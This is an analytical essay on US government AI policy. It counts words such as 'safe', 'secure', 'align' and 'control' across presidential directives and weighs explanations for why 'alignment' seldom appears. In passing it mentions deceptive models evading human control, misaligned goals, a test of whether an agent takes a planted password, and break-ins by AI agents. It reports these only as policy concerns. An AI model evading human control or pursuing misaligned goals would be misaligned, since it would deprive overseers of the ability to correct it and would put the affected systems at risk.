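The table compares three presidential directives on advanced models. It uses the Federal Register text for Order 14110 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) and Order 14409, and the White House text for NSM-25.

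The counts include section headings but leave out titles of documents and names of agencies, boards and jobs. "Safe" covers "safety", "safely" and "unsafe", but not "safeguard". "Secure" covers "security", but not "cybersecurity" or "national security", because "national security" would dominate the counts for NSM-25. The other rows also include related forms, such as "trustworthiness" and "controlled". Figures in brackets are uses per 1,000 words, based on rounded document lengths. Counting by hand may have missed one or two uses of the more common words, but not enough to affect the comparisons.

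| | Order 14110 (2023) | NSM-25 (2024) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| Safe | 43 (2.2) | 46 (4.6) | 0 |
| Secure | 44 (2.2) | 32 (3.2) | 4 (3.6) |
| Trustworthy | 7 (0.4) | 20 (2.0) | 0 |
| Robust | 2 (0.1) | 6 (0.6) | 0 |
| Control | 4 (0.2) | 11 (1.1) | 0 |
| Align | 3 (0.2) | 4 (0.4) | 0 |

NSM-25 seems far more concerned with trustworthiness than Order 14110, mostly because it repeats one phrase more often. "Safe, secure, and trustworthy", or the same three words as nouns, appears 18 times in NSM-25 and five times in the order. Outside that phrase, "trustworthy" appears only twice in each document.

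The zero counts for Order 14409 are also hard to interpret because the order is so short. At Order 14110's rate, a text of 1,100 words would contain "safe" about 2.4 times on average, and if the word were scattered at random, about 9 per cent of such texts would not contain it (e^−2.4 ≈ 0.09). At NSM-25's rate, the average would be about five uses and the chance of none under 1 per cent. The absence of "safe" is therefore moderately good evidence of a change. The absence of "align", "control", "robust" and "trustworthy" is almost no evidence, since at Order 14110's rates a text this short would probably contain none of them.

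The result is clearer for "cybersecurity", which rose from 0.4 uses per 1,000 words in Order 14110 to about 5.5 in Order 14409. The word occurs eight times in the first order and six times in the second, which is less than a fifteenth as long.

Word-frequency rates would be misleading for OMB's memoranda. In M-24-10, Young used "safety-impacting AI" as the label for a legal category and repeated it in many rules, so OMB's switch to "high-impact AI" in 2025 removed many uses of "safety". Rates would also be misleading for the accord, which is so short that a single use of "alignment" would give it a higher rate than any of the longer documents.

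### What "align" and "control" refer to

Forms of "align" occur 18 times in Order 14110, NSM-25, and the introduction and three pillars of the 2025 Action Plan, but never to mean that a model's goals match what people intend.

| What has to align | Order 14110 | NSM-25 | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, budgets, contracts, training or governments | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| The government's AI innovation, with democratic values | 0 | 1 | 0 |
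| An AI system, with privacy law | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A model, with a political party's opinions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A model, with what people intend | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The meaning of "control" varies even more. Order 14110 uses it for test conditions, access to databases of dangerous DNA sequences, dominant firms' hold on key inputs, and the human control that a deceptive model might evade. In NSM-25, six of the 11 uses concern "controlled information", a category of sensitive documents. Another four mean various safeguards, and one is the "human chain of command and control". Only two of the 15 uses in these two documents concern people's authority over AI.

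"Robust" usually describes the government's own work. Both uses in Order 14110 describe evaluations, and only one of the six in NSM-25 describes AI systems. The other five describe things such as policies and competition for contracts.

Officials have explained why they dislike "safety". Vance associated it with hand-wringing, and Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation when he took the word out of AISI's name. Those remarks don't explain why "alignment" is rare, since it was just as rare under Biden. There are five plausible explanations, and they predict different things about the documents.

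### Drafters may prefer properties they can test

Officials may avoid naming properties they can't measure. The rules that decide which models are covered fit this idea fairly well. Order 14110 used a count of computing operations and a list of dangerous capabilities, and Order 14409 uses a benchmark of hacking ability. In the accord, the companies' promise about hacking, which an investigator can check, is firmer than their promise about alignment.

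Ease of testing does not explain the vocabulary as a whole. "Trustworthy" is at least as hard to test as "aligned", yet NSM-25 uses it 20 times. The memorandum gave a working group 210 days to recommend purchasing rules that would ensure "objective metrics" for the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI, so officials adopted the word before asking for ways to measure it. Trump's officials did much the same with "steerable" in NSPM-11, which required steerability months before standard tests for it were due.

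Alignment can also be partly tested. A test could count how often a benefits agent takes a planted password. That wouldn't settle what the agent is ultimately pursuing, just as counting how often a model refuses to give bomb recipes doesn't settle whether the model is safe.

The demand for tests explains why alignment was missing from thresholds and definitions, but not why it was missing from preambles, research topics and statements of principle.

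### NIST had already supplied a vocabulary

If drafters took their words from NIST, they would use the terms on its 2023 list of trustworthy characteristics and start to mention misalignment once NIST did. Documents from the Biden years largely fit this prediction.

Order 14110 relied repeatedly on NIST. It required the agency to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework. It also required the Commerce Department to follow the framework's principles when planning international work on AI standards, which might cover "AI nomenclature and terminology". M-24-10 encouraged agencies to take further practices from the framework.

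NIST's guide then listed misalignment among the risks of generative AI, and OMB quoted the guide in the footnote to M-24-18. The mention was minor, but its placement fits this explanation.

If officials left out alignment because they were following NIST's framework, that still doesn't explain why NIST left it out. Officials could also choose different words when they wanted to. Order 14110 mentions "the evasion of human control", which isn't on NIST's list, and in 2025 the White House chose "interpretability" and "control" for its research programme. Officials followed NIST closely under Biden and much less afterwards, though NSPM-11 still borrowed NIST's broad meaning of robustness.

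### Security threats ranked higher

On this view, officials worried more about hackers, weapons and foreign spies than about models with the wrong goals. If so, they would set deadlines and tests mainly for those security threats, and would address alignment only when misalignment started to look like a security problem.

The second part of that prediction was accurate. The accord followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, and the word "alignment" appeared alongside a list of security risks.

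The deadlines mostly fit this pattern too. NSM-25 set the NSA a deadline for classified tests of hacking ability but ordered no such tests for autonomy. Even the NSA's instructions were about misuse by people, since the agency was to find out how far AI systems, "if misused", could speed up cyberattacks. NSM-25's opening section recognised that harm could occur "even without malicious intent", but few of the testing tasks addressed such harm.

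Security priorities explain the documents of 2025 and 2026 much better than those of 2023, including Order 14110. The order uses "safe" and "secure" almost equally often, and it also covers tenant screening, robocalls and visas for foreign engineers. An order that broad could have included a paragraph on alignment without taking anything away from security.

### The word raises the question of whose values

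A government that calls for aligned models has to decide whom they should align with. If drafters left out the word "alignment" to avoid that argument, they would probably also have avoided other statements about the values a model should have.

In July 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14319 set out which values should and should not shape the answers of models that agencies buy, without using any form of "align". The government was apparently comfortable using the noun for a foreign government's values, since the Action Plan proposed testing Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". Michael Depp, who welcomed the idea in a CNAS commentary, restated it as evaluating "alignment with CCP values".

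Biden's officials also wrote about values. NSM-25 says the government's AI innovation should align with democratic values, and several sections of Order 14110 concern equity and civil rights. But the officials did not specify who prevails when a developer, a customer and the public want different things from the same model. The accord doesn't specify this either, which probably made it easier for six competing companies to sign. Vagueness about whose values count can be a reason to use the word as well as to avoid it.

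This explanation has less support in the documents than the other four. It might still describe what happened in drafting meetings, since officials rarely publish the sentences they removed.

### The word already had a bureaucratic meaning

Federal staff so routinely write "align with" to mean "comply with" that "aligned AI" might sound like AI that complies with existing policy. If drafters worried about this confusion, they would probably also have avoided or defined other words that have an established meaning in government work.

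"Control" conflicts with ordinary usage at least as badly. In NSM-25 it usually refers to documents that an official must keep locked away. Yet Order 14110 warned of models that evade human control, the Action Plan put "Control" in a heading about research, and NSPM-11 asked for "controllable" systems. "Security" has even more meanings and is also still in use.

Drafters can also prevent confusion by defining "alignment". Order 14110 defines 33 other terms, and adding this one would have taken one sentence. The word's bureaucratic meaning makes it harder to search federal documents for evidence of concern about AI alignment, but it is a weak reason for an official to leave the word out.

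NIST's vocabulary therefore best explains the wording of Biden's documents, while the priority given to security threats best explains the wording of Trump's. The preference for testable properties also helps explain the thresholds in both.

### From "safety" to "security"?

In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service described Order 14409 as continuing "an apparent shift in focus" from AI safety to AI security. Its example of safety under Order 14110 was "encoding alignment with human values", and its example of security was "protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks".

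The word "safe" disappeared, "cybersecurity" became far more frequent, and the kinds of danger that trigger government attention narrowed from several to one. Hiring plans also shifted toward cybersecurity. Order 14110 called for a government-wide effort to recruit AI and data specialists, whereas the recruitment clause in Order 14409 concerns cybersecurity specialists.

The example of safety is harder to defend. None of Order 14110's three uses of "align" concerns human values, and the order doesn't direct anyone to encode such values in a general-purpose model. The closest it comes is in section 8, on health care, which required a task force to plan for the "incorporation of equity principles in AI-enabled technologies". That could fairly count as encoding a value, but it is only one value in one sector. It would mean, for example, checking whether a diagnostic tool works equally well for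 different groups of patients, which wouldn't show whether the tool was pursuing the right goal.

The order's remark that AI "reflects the principles" of its makers, users and data is weak support for the gloss, because it describes what the drafters believed about AI and doesn't direct anyone to do anything.

The example of security is also slightly inaccurate. Biden's 2024 memorandum defined AI security as protecting AI from attack and theft, and Order 14110 had already required reports on how companies guarded their model weights. The bigger change in Order 14409 was its concern with attacks that use AI. The Congressional Research Service recognises this elsewhere in the same document, describing AI as "an emerging attack vector".

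Some of the security work also began under Biden's Order 14110, the supposed safety order. Section 4.3 gave the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security 180 days to each complete a pilot project using AI to find and fix flaws in critical government software. The clearinghouse in Order 14409 does similar work on a larger scale, with companies taking part. The Congressional Research Service notes that a company that volunteers a model for review under Order 14409 may face questions about its training data and red-teaming results, and companies faced questions about red-teaming under Order 14110 too.

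The US government moved from a long list of harms that included cyberattacks to a short list with cyberattacks at the top. The long list never explicitly included alignment.

### Budgets and staffing as a check

A sceptic could object that these word counts only measure rhetoric. Agencies do what they have the money and staff to do, whatever the preamble calls it, so budgets should be better evidence of priorities than wording.

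The table shows the two kinds of evidence side by side. For the accord, it includes a plan for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

| Document | Wording | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | "Safe" 43 times | A hiring drive for AI specialists; the only dollar figure is up to $2 million in prizes for groups that help small businesses |
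| NSM-25 | "Safe" 46 times | Four dated tasks for AISI to lead, and a part in several led by or shared with other agencies; AISI had little money or staff |
| Action Plan | "Safety" once in its three pillars | Led to AI Forge, which offers up to $1.5 million for each first-round research project |
| Order 14409 | "Safe" never; "cybersecurity" six times | Existing budgets; more cybersecurity specialists |
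| Accord | "Alignment" of models | The companies' own staff and auditors; a planned ten-person board |

A document's wording is a poor guide to the resources that follow, and ranking NSM-25 and the Action Plan by their language would get the order of spending wrong. NSM-25 uses "safe" at the highest rate, but it assigned most of its unclassified testing to an institute that couldn't easily afford it. The Action Plan barely mentions safety, yet it led to a DARPA programme that explicitly funds research on misaligned goals.

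The objection is therefore strong, but budgets are flawed evidence too. Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, so its costs are hidden inside larger accounts, and the NSA's part of the work is classified. The only cost the order assigns to a particular department is the cost of publishing it, which the Pentagon pays. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury's budget for the 2027 fiscal year did not specifically request money for the new clearinghouse. Presidents normally send their budgets to Congress early in the year, so the request probably predates the June order, and the omission may not be a sign of neglect.

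Staffing rules can be more revealing because they specify who has to spend time on something. M-24-10 required the larger agencies to have a senior official as Chief AI Officer and a governance board, chaired by the deputy head, that met at least twice a year. The heads of these agencies had to find the resources in existing budgets or ask for more. Trump's OMB replaced that memorandum and much of its language about equity and safety, but it kept the Chief AI Officers, which is better evidence of continuity than the adjectives in either text.

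The changes of wording that predict changes in work are mostly in lists of duties. When Lutnick left system autonomy out of CAISI's published tasks, he removed a subject that the institute's staff had been told to test. When OMB dropped the requirement to tell people about adverse decisions, claimants lost a protection. Trump could probably have removed "safe" from the title of an order without either effect. Comparing a new document's tasks with those in the document it replaces is therefore a better first step in finding what has changed than comparing their adjectives.
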